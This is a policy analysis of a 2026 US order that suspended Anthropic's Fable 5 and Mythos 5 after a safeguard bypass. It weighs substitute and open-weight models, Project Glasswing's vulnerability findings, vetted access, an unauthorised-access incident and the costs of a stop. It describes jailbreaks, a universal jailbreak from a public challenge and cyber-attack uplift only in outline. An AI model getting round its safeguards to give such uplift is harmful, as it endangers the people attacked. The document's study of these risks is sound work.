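Both Kimi K3 and the American models can complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network. But at these success rates, an attacker would need about ten attempts per success with Kimi K3 and fewer than two with the best American models. Kimi K3 could not substitute for the American models on the hardest stage of ExploitBench, which uses real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

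Low prices can make up for some unreliability. AISI put the cost of a full-length attempt on a simulated network at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal with thousands of possible targets can accept many cheap failures, but a spy with one well-guarded target often can't, because the first failure may alert the defenders.

These results do not show that Fable 5 itself was hard to replace, because more than one American model performed at that level. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so a member of the public would have needed a jailbreak to get the same results. But Moussouris says that rivals have fewer guardrails than Fable 5, so an attacker who wanted help at that level could try to jailbreak one of them instead, perhaps more easily. The order could prevent much harm only if Fable 5 offered something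 that its rivals lacked or guarded better.

### An experiment that could settle it

Mowshowitz proposes a test of whether Amazon's technique gave attackers anything new. Testers would choose real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found a flaw and built an exploit, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had failed to do so. People who did not know where the flaw was would then attack the software using Fable 5 and the technique, while others tried with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

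The design is good because it uses flaws on which Mythos has a known advantage, which Amazon's examples could not provide. Adding a group that uses Mythos 5 without its safeguards would also show how much of the model's ability the bypass had released. Every group would need equally skilled people and the same time and budget, and the testers would need to record the cost and number of attempts as well as the successes. About 30 attempts per group would usually be enough to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 40% one.

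If people using Fable 5 did no better than those using GPT-5.5, the substitution objection would hold for this bypass. If they came close to the Mythos 5 group, officials would have been right to worry, even though Amazon's own examples were harmless. If the result fell in between, officials could weigh how much the bypass helped against the downsides of a stop.

Anthropic and the government could have run such a test while the order was in force, since Anthropic had both models and CAISI was already testing the safeguards. If they did, neither has published the results. The testers would have to work on isolated copies of the software and report any flaws to its makers, which security laboratories do routinely.

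### How far behind open-weight models are

Governments have the least control over open-weight substitutes, because users can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that recent open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

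AISI matched each open model to a closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model released seven months before it. DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was therefore greater than the headline range suggests.

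Other estimates from 2026 are similar. On 4 June, eight days before the order, AISI's Andrew Strait put the lag at five to seven months, according to Figueiredo's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (2026). In May, Dario Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also matched that model with Opus 4.6. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind.

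The lag may have disappeared for some simpler work. In November the Israeli security firm A Security planted flaws in web applications and tested two Chinese open-weight models against five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did best, finding 93% of the flaws in every run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The test included no Anthropic models, and each model worked inside the firm's own attack system, which may have narrowed the differences between them.

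In another test, the evaluation company Vals had models carry out multi-stage attacks on imitation company networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, compared with 81% for OpenAI's restricted Daybreak, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. Those figures measure progress through set instructions, so they are weaker evidence of a model's ability to find an original route into a network.

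A single estimate of the lag therefore hides large differences between tasks. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, about three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, but it completed no exploits on the browser test. AISI also warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### How long a stop can matter

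Once attackers can download an equal model, keeping the original off the market prevents almost no further harm. If $T$ is the length of a stop and $L$ is the time from its start until an equal substitute arrives, the stop can reduce harm for at most

$$\min(T, L).$$

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive between early October 2026 and early January 2027. A stop of a few weeks would end well before then, so the lag does not make the June order pointless. An indefinite stop would lose most of its effect on attackers around the new year but would continue to burden customers and defenders. If an unrestricted rival model was already as capable and as easy to misuse on 12 June, $L$ was zero from the start.

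A delay of a few months can still be valuable because frontier models improve quickly. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, and one seven months ahead about 2.8 times as long. AISI calls the gap "preparation time" for defenders, who can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally capable models.

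A restriction might also lengthen the lag by denying rivals a model to learn from. Moussouris says that Chinese developers have advanced partly by distilling American models, but that losing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only inconvenienced them and didn't slow them down, because they carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models. She offers no measurements, but her explanation is plausible. It is another case of an order aimed at one company failing because rivals could use other companies' models.

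### When each model excuses the next

Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether removing one model would help, but it works less well as a rule for a whole industry. If Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were equally useful to attackers, removing only one would prevent nothing, and each developer could truthfully say this about its own model, even though removing both might prevent a great deal.

Small increases can also add up. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points over the best model already available. Every developer can call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the chance has risen by 20 points. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows for a similar build-up, because the company said it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

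Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks uses the same moving baseline, which makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix a single jailbreak. But an official who used only that measure would approve every model that matched an earlier release, even if that release had been a mistake.

The availability of substitutes is a strong argument against singling out one company, but it does not show that the capability is safe to release. An order covering every American model with the same ability would remove the closest substitutes, but with much greater drawbacks. Attackers would still have GLM-5.2 and any later open-weight models, and the protection would last only until one of those matched the restricted models.

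## Can defenders keep access while adversaries are kept out?

Developers can keep a powerful model away from most attackers for a few months while selected defenders use it. The benefit of this delay depends on how many flaws people repair in that time. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos with defenders, reports of flaws in open-source software have far outnumbered repairs. A group of outsiders also gained unauthorised access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

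### How much a head start is worth

If defenders get a model first, they can repair flaws before attackers have a tool that would find them. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives this as the reason for the programme, since the company expected many developers to have equally capable models soon.

Suppose a company's software contains 100 flaws that a new model could find, and its engineers use the model to repair 15% of the remaining flaws each month. After $m$ months, the number left is

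$$100 \times 0.85^m.$$

That leaves 85 flaws after one month, 61 after three and 38 after six, so about 62% are gone if attackers need six months to get an equal model. If they need only four, the short end of AISI's estimate for open-weight models, 48% are gone.

This argument supports letting defenders use a model before the public does. It gives much less support to the June order, which also took Mythos 5 away from defenders. Even if the engineers in the example had kept the model, they would have repaired only about nine of the 100 flaws in the 18 days before the government lifted the order.

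The example also assumes that engineers can repair flaws about as fast as the model finds them. Suppose a larger company has 1,000 flaws, finds 150 a month and repairs 30. After six months it has found 900 and repaired 180. An attacker who then gets an equal model can find most of the 720 flaws that the company has listed but not repaired. Repairing flaws twice as fast would have doubled the benefit, but finding them faster would not have helped. The company also has to protect its list, which would save a thief months of searching.

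New code also brings new flaws. If programmers add 20 flaws a month to the original 100 and engineers repair 15% of the total each month, the number of flaws rises towards 133, where repairs match additions.

A patch protects users only once they install it. Until then, it can give attackers "a complete blueprint" for an exploit, as Jim Reavis, head of the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, warned in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released sooner. A flaw patched just before the 90-day limit could therefore stay private for about four and a half months, longer than a four-month head start.

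### What Glasswing found and fixed

On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) named partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the security firm CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. By late May about 50 organisations had used Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reported that together they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet services company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

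Anthropic did not say how many of these flaws the partners had fixed in total. Its best example is Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the better model may not explain the whole difference.

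The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic asks people to trust figures it will not explain. Anthropic says it cannot describe unpatched flaws without endangering users. That is a good reason to withhold the details, but it doesn't prevent partners from publishing how many flaws they have fixed.

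The record is much better for open-source software because Anthropic publishes a running count of reports and patches. It used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to scan more than 1,000 projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the early totals, and Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
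| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. If that backlog grew steadily, maintainers repaired roughly 3% of it each month, compared with 15% in the first example. At 3% a month, a six-month head start would let maintainers fix only about 17% of the flaws.

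The true rate may be higher. Anthropic misses some repairs that maintainers don't announce, and some of the reports were too recent for anyone to have acted on. Other reports described bugs that maintainers did not consider worth fixing as security problems.

Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws by November and confirmed 6,009 as real, or 94%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "real" includes duplicates and bugs the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The figure therefore shows that the model seldom reports a bug that doesn't exist, but it is weak evidence of how many of the bugs matter.

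Only 1,862 of the reported flaws had gone through that review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unreviewed findings, and warns that these may include false alarms. Its reviewers cannot keep up either, and Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are waiting to be reported because it lacks the capacity.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had found 202 in September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeated 217 as the programme's total.

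Anthropic counted 629 repaired flaws on the same date. The ledger omits most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, which may explain why it lists fewer repairs. VulnCheck also compares the 217 with all 37,966 possible flaws, most of which nobody had yet checked or reported. Maintainers cannot fix flaws they have not heard about, so it is fairer to compare patches with reports, which gives a rate of 12% instead of less than 1%.

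VulnCheck probably also misreads the duplicates in the ledger, which Anthropic defines as bugs that its own models had reported twice. VulnCheck treats more than 1,600 of them as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic waited.

VulnCheck also traced the discovery of 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence of attacks on only two. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attacks would also be rare if defenders had used their head start to patch the flaws first. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the flaws with others of similar severity that Anthropic did not find.

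Companies seem to patch their software much faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic reported that business customers of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and explained that they were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. However, the tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on public sale. The result therefore shows that defenders can make good use of AI, but not that they needed early access to a restricted model.

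### The work that reaches maintainers

By May several open-source maintainers had told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that scans projects for maintainers who sign up and sends them the results without human review.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that early on 5 November he received one email claiming 45 vulnerabilities. He and his colleagues confirmed five, all of low severity. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs, and one to be completely wrong, because its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described.

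Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, close to the 94% on Anthropic's dashboard, but only 11% described a vulnerability. Stenberg praises the quality of the reports and says the nonsense he used to receive from AI has practically gone. He now has too many good reports. Each runs to hundreds of lines, and many describe combinations of settings that no user is likely to choose. Some included a usable patch, but most repairs still needed a person to work through the report and write the fix.

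The scanner can also find serious flaws. An Anthropic researcher used it to discover one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, which could let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file. Stenberg thinks a successful attack would be very difficult, and his team fixed the flaw before he described it. A maintainer who ignored all AI reports would have missed the flaw.

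The workload has already reduced curl's head start, which depends on defenders knowing about a flaw before attackers do. Since 26 October the project has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, so that more volunteers can help. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them, but sees no way to avoid it. The project still handles serious flaws in private, but no longer has the staff to do so for lesser ones.

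### When both sides have the same model

Defenders' head start ends when attackers get an equally capable model. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that growing investment by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. One of their examples was the search for software flaws.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability $f$. Defenders repair everything they find. An attacker can use only the flaws that the defenders missed, and on average there are

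$$20 \times f \times (1 - f).$$

If both sides have tools that find 10% of flaws, the attacker has 1.8 usable flaws on average. That number rises to five when the tools find half the flaws, and falls back to 1.8 when they find 90%, because the defenders have found and repaired nearly all of them. Better tools therefore help attackers until each side can find half the flaws, and help defenders after that.

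This result depends on defenders repairing what they find. If they repair only a share $r$ of it, the attacker's average becomes

$$20 \times f \times (1 - rf).$$

This expression peaks at $f = 1/(2r)$. If defenders repair less than half of the flaws they find, the peak lies above $f = 1$, the highest value $f$ can take, so every improvement in the tools helps the attacker. Maintainers had patched 12% of reported flaws by November. At that rate, tools that find 90% of flaws would leave an attacker with about 16 of the 20.

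An attacker and a defender who run the same model will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who fixes everything the model finds leaves fewer flaws for the attacker than the formula predicts. But an attacker can spend a whole budget searching one valuable program, while its maintainers may only be able to afford an occasional scan.

In recent work, researchers mostly expect attackers to gain first, including Wenbo Guo, Yujin Potter and colleagues in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025). An attacker can tolerate many failures, while a defender needs a repair that works reliably and must then install it on every affected machine. In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance similarly warned that attackers would gain "disproportionate benefit" because organisations had not designed their patching for so many flaws, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA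 warns IT pros to prepare* (2026).

Whether equal access favours defenders or attackers therefore depends on the system. The owner of the billing website can repair a missing check and update the only copy the same day, so she gains a lot from a tool that finds it. A manufacturer of home routers may write a repair just as quickly, but many of its customers will never install it, so attackers gain more and can keep using the flaw for years.

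Defenders can also protect themselves without relying on patches. Anthropic recommends requiring a second proof of identity at login, choosing safer default settings and keeping full activity logs. These measures can limit the damage from a flaw that nobody has found yet.

### Who gets in, and what they get

*Vetted access* means giving a capability only to users a developer or government has checked. It can extend defenders' head start beyond the date when the developer would otherwise have released the model to everyone. The 2026 schemes differ in who does the checking and how much of the capability each user gets.

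| Scheme | Who chooses the users | What users get | How others watch its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic, in consultation with US agencies | Mythos Preview, and from June Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards | From June, Anthropic keeps a record of all traffic for 30 days |
| Trusted partners in Lutnick's letter of 26 June | The Commerce Department | Mythos 5 | Anthropic keeps the same records, and Commerce can change the list |
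| Preview of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Early use of a new model | OpenAI tells the government who is taking part |
| Claude Security, from August | Anthropic, from among its business customers | The results of a Mythos 5 scan of their own code | Anthropic runs the model itself |

Lutnick's letter also exempted the foreign employees of the listed organisations, so officials had in effect decided that a listed company could supervise its own staff. Andrew Reddie points out that such arrangements turn companies into gatekeepers that have to judge users' intentions while having commercial reasons to serve them (Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

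A legal analysis on Mondaq describes another developer's announcement on 26 June. It does not name the company, but the details fit OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol. At the government's request, the developer first gave access to a few trusted partners and told officials who they were. It called this a short-term step and expected a wider release within weeks. The government had used a legal order against a different company two weeks earlier, but in this case it obtained a staged release by asking.

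In September OpenAI instead restricted access by feature. It offered paying customers a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. OpenAI planned to relax the limits for more defenders through its Daybreak programme. Google restricted access to the whole model when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google.

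Restricting a whole model prevents the public from using it for harmless purposes as well as dangerous ones. Restricting only the cybersecurity features avoids that problem, but then the developer has to rely on safeguards that a jailbreak might defeat.

Claude Security avoids much of this trade-off because customers never use Mythos 5 directly. Anthropic runs the model on code the customer owns and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, as SecurityWeek reported in August. A person must approve each repair. An attacker who stole a customer's account could still learn about flaws in that customer's software, but could not tell the model to break into someone else's. The design does not help professional testers who need to build exploits or attack a live network with its owner's permission. It also depends on Anthropic knowing who owns the code, which is difficult with open-source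 software because anyone can copy it.

### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Members of a private Discord group gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview, the first restricted release, on the day it was announced, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays a Bloomberg report. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had valid login details. The group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's practices, which hackers had earlier taken from the AI training company Mercor, according to Fortune (2026).

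The group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and there was no sign that it had broken into Anthropic's own systems. But Fortune wrote on 23 April, more than two weeks after the announcement, that the group had used the model continuously and still had access. Bloomberg's source said the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

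How the group got in is more worrying than what it did with the access. It used login details belonging to someone working for Anthropic's supplier, so a perfect list of Glasswing partners would not have kept it out. This is good evidence that a foreign intelligence service could get in by recruiting or hacking one contractor. The incident is weak evidence about how quickly Anthropic would notice a criminal, because harmless use attracts less attention than an attack would.

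Each new partner can repair more software but also gives outsiders another way in, so the risk of a leak grows with the number of participants. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance a year of letting an outsider in, a programme with 50 organisations would have about a 39% chance of at least one leak in a year. With 200 organisations, the chance would be about 87%. The 1% is invented, but the risk would grow with the number of organisations for any fixed chance per organisation.

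A leaked account is still less harmful than a downloadable model. Anthropic can close the account once it learns of the leak, and use the 30 days of records to see what the intruder asked for. It could do neither if someone stole the model's parameters.

Vetting can also fail because people disagree about who deserves trust. In the dispute over the South Korean carrier, Anthropic admitted a customer that officials thought was too close to China, and the public evidence did not settle who was right. A published admission standard would not prevent every such dispute, but companies would know in advance what might exclude them. It would also make it harder for a developer to admit a lucrative customer, or for an official to exclude a disfavoured one, without giving a reason.

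### Small maintainers and foreign defenders

Vetted access favours organisations that a developer already knows, but people outside those organisations write much important software. According to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, curl's maintainer, Stenberg, was supposed to get access to Mythos Preview through Glasswing, but after problems with the setup a third party ran the scan for him and found one vulnerability. A maintainer who only receives results cannot ask the model about a doubtful finding or have it attack a proposed fix.

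In August Anthropic set up the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for open-source security. TNW (2026) reports that it will pay for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs, and finding designs that rule out whole classes of attack. But the fund consists of Claude credits, and Stenberg's account suggests that maintainers' main shortage is people's time. Credits help if a model can write repairs that need little checking, but only some of the patches sent to curl met that standard.

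Foreign defenders depend on American decisions even more. On 2 June, Anthropic announced access for organisations in 15 countries, and ten days later the order cut off Mythos 5 for all of them. When the government let Mythos 5 return on 26 June, only approved US organisations got it at first. The Dutch government had voiced concern in May about the model's ability to build complete attack chains, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. An allied government that fears such attacks has an interest in using the model to prepare for them.

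Anthropic has allowed Glasswing partners to share what they find with regulators and open-source maintainers. This spreads some of the benefit without giving anyone else the model, and it works well for widely used software. For example, a Dutch hospital is safer when Mozilla repairs Firefox. But an American partner has little reason to scan the hospital's own patient-records system, and the hospital cannot scan it with Mythos 5 unless someone in the United States approves.

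## When does the security risk outweigh the costs of stopping a release?

Even a fairly small chance that a model really helps attackers can justify taking it offline for a day or two. A longer stop is harder to defend, because by then someone has had time to test how dangerous the model is.

### The break-even probability

On 12 June officials already knew that someone had got past Fable 5's safeguards, but they could not be sure that the bypass gave attackers real uplift. Let $u$ be the probability that it did, $h$ the harm that each day of a stop would prevent in that case, and $c$ the cost of each day. A day's stop is worthwhile when

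$$u \cdot h > c,$$

so the break-even probability is $c/h$.

The harm $h$ would fall on the victims of attacks, such as a bank's customers. It excludes any harm attackers could do just as well with another model. The cost $c$ falls partly on the developer, which loses sales. Its customers lose work they had built around the model, defenders take longer to find flaws, and foreign governments lose access.

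Officials may set $u$ too high, because the public would blame them for ignoring a warning before an attack but would seldom blame them for a company's lost sales. A developer may set $u$ too low, because it would lose those sales if the release were stopped.

Suppose, using invented figures, that real uplift would cause $400 million of harm a day and stopping the release would cost $50 million a day. Stopping the release then breaks even when the probability of real uplift is 12.5%. For scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day from all its products.

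If officials put the chance of real uplift at 20%, each day of the stop prevents an average of $80 million in harm and costs $50 million. A two-day stop while experts test the claim therefore saves an average of $60 million after costs. If officials put the chance below 12.5%, they would do better to leave the model online during the test, since the experts can do their work without cutting off public access.

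If the test shows no uplift, keeping the model offline for another 16 days prevents nothing and wastes $800 million. The test period and those 16 days add up to the 18 days that the June order lasted.

The conclusion holds even if the test is wrong fairly often. If the test is right 90% of the time, a reassuring result lowers $u$ from 20% to about 3%. Extending the stop by sixteen days would then prevent about $170 million of harm on average, far less than the $800 million it would cost. An alarming result would raise $u$ to about 69% and make a longer stop easy to justify.

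A reassuring test result should count for less if the test covers only part of the danger, as Anthropic's comparison did. Such a gap is a reason to run a more complete test while the model is offline.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Attackers keep any exploit they obtain from a model, but a developer can restore access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 the day after the order ended. In a 1974 paper on environmental preservation, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when one choice is irreversible and better information may arrive, keeping the decision open has a value of its own, even for someone indifferent to risk. An official who compared only a permanent ban with a permanent release would miss the value of deciding again after a test.

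In the break-even calculation, $h$ should therefore include all the later damage from exploits that attackers obtain on a given day. But Arrow and Fisher's argument gives a reason to prolong a stop only if waiting will produce new information, so it doesn't apply if nobody is testing the claim or the results are already known.

The possibility of a rare disaster can also lower the break-even probability. Martin Weitzman, another economist, argued in a 2009 paper on climate change that very unlikely but extreme outcomes can dominate the expected loss. The $400 million in the example could be an average of $100 million a day in 99 cases out of 100 and $30 billion a day in the other. An official who ignored the extreme case would put the break-even probability at 50%. One who gave the extreme case a 5% chance instead of 1% would put the break-even probability at about 3%. Nobody can measure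 such small chances reliably, so two careful officials could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence about the bypass.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because precautions create risks too. The June order created a risk by taking a tool away from defenders, as Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security firm Veracode, pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). If criminals broke into a hospital through a flaw that Mythos 5 would have found that month, nobody could undo that harm either.

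Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as officials count their costs. This is the most favourable standard for the June order, since Bessent feared damage to the whole financial system. But officials would still need to explain how the bypass could plausibly lead to such a disaster, and they have not published an explanation.

Officials may also have evidence they can't share publicly. If an informant reported that a foreign service was about to use a bypass, publishing that could expose the informant. Outsiders would then underestimate $u$. But secret evidence may also be weak, and officials can show it to a reviewer with a security clearance. In June, the main technical evidence came from a private company, and Anthropic said it had read the report it believed was behind the order. Any secret evidence would have to concern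 something else, such as who was trying to use the bypass.

The argument that access can be restored also leaves out lasting costs. Let $F$ be the cost that any stop causes, however short, for example because customers no longer trust the supplier. A stop of $d$ days is worthwhile when

$$d(uh - c) > F.$$

The two-day stop in the example gains $60 million, so any lasting cost above that would make it a loss. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 16 hours in the first half of 2026, so even a slight loss of trust could matter more than the two days offline.

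American officials have more reason to count Anthropic's lost sales when customers move to a Chinese supplier than when they move to OpenAI. If a customer moves to OpenAI, one American company gains what another loses, and the wider loss is the trouble of switching and any drop in quality.

### What the June shutdown cost

Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most could go back to what they had used the week before. Companies that had already built Fable 5 into their products faced more work. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to find and reroute any internal tool that called the suspended models. Some companies might not have known they were affected, because their software switched to the latest model automatically.

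By 16 June, nearly 150 security leaders had signed the open letter against the order. Stamos said officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). He exaggerated, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could still do much of this work, but he was right that developers might restrict defensive uses to avoid a similar order. The classifier Anthropic added to end the dispute blocked harmless coding more often, and continued to do so after the models came back.

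The financial damage to Anthropic seems to have been modest. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) kept its median estimate of the company's value 90 days after its share sale near $1.1 trillion. The low end of its range fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the order ended. FutureSearch expected investors to keep allowing for another shutdown. These are one forecaster's estimates, but they fit the view that a short stop can have a lasting cost.

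Anthropic's sales show no obvious damage from the June stop. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz considers that growth slow for Anthropic, but he blames unpopular models, Fable's data-retention rules and competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and does not mention the stop. Revenue might have been higher without it.

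Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the government could impose similar restrictions again, and that such actions could cause "significant reputational harm". But Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) ties the warning about "material revenue losses" to the government's actions in February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Prospectuses also list many risks that never happen, so these warnings are weak evidence of actual losses.

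Some evidence suggests that customers moved to Chinese suppliers. American companies' use of Chinese AI services surged in June, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. But the same report says that some Chinese models cost as little as a twentieth of Claude Mythos's price, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase switched because of rising fees.

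The shift was also under way before the order could have had much effect. On 16 June, Fortune (2026) reported that in the previous week Chinese companies had supplied the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that offers many developers' models. The order came on the Friday evening of that week. In August, Fortune (2026) reported figures from the payments company Ramp showing that, among businesses that spend money on AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open-source and Chinese models had risen from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. The June order may have sped up this trend, but price explains more of it.

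Politicians in allied countries reacted more strongly than the sales figures might suggest. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, said that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight", according to Bracy. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the shutdown an example of what can happen when countries rely too heavily on particular models.

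Semafor wrote that the order had united European leaders behind calls for the continent to build its own frontier models. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order another step towards normalising such cut-offs. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, a European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". The Commission had proposed its technological sovereignty package earlier in June, so the order strengthened an existing policy.

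Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own models, but Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could build one to match Fable 5. Röttger preferred to secure access through contracts and data-centre investments, backed by the threat of trade measures. His proposal could work sooner, because Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity to run them. But a contract would protect European customers only if the American government agreed to respect it.

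The lack of alternatives limits how quickly foreign customers can leave. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 46% of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in home markets, but 43% said cost and performance still mattered more than sovereignty (Birchall, 2026, *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*). Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that open Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some uses, but that no country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to worry the administration.

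The allied cost is therefore likely to grow slowly, and American officials can easily leave it out of $c$. Each further stop would increase it by giving foreign governments another reason to pay for a back-up.

### Would the same standard halt every release?

On the night of the order, Anthropic argued that recalling models over a narrow potential jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied that standard to every developer. Every available model has at least one narrow jailbreak, so a rule against all jailbreaks would forbid every model.

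Anthropic is right that no developer could meet such a rule. The company had already tested a specialised defence in a public challenge, and participants broke it completely and found a universal jailbreak. They needed five days and about 3,700 hours of combined work, according to The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

A rule that applied only to severe jailbreaks would stop fewer releases. Suppose 20 new models all have minor bypasses, and one also has a bypass that lets users build browser exploits they could not build with any other tool. A zero-jailbreak rule would stop all 20, while a severity threshold would stop one. Anthropic's argument is not an objection to a severity threshold. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and it later proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks.

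Officials do not seem to have applied a zero-jailbreak rule in June. They left Opus 4.8 online, although more known jailbreaks worked on it than on Fable 5. Sacks also described the bypass as one that opened up Mythos's cyber capabilities. A severity threshold could have justified the order if he was right, but not if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things. The dispute is again about uplift, and the warning about halting every release does not help settle it.

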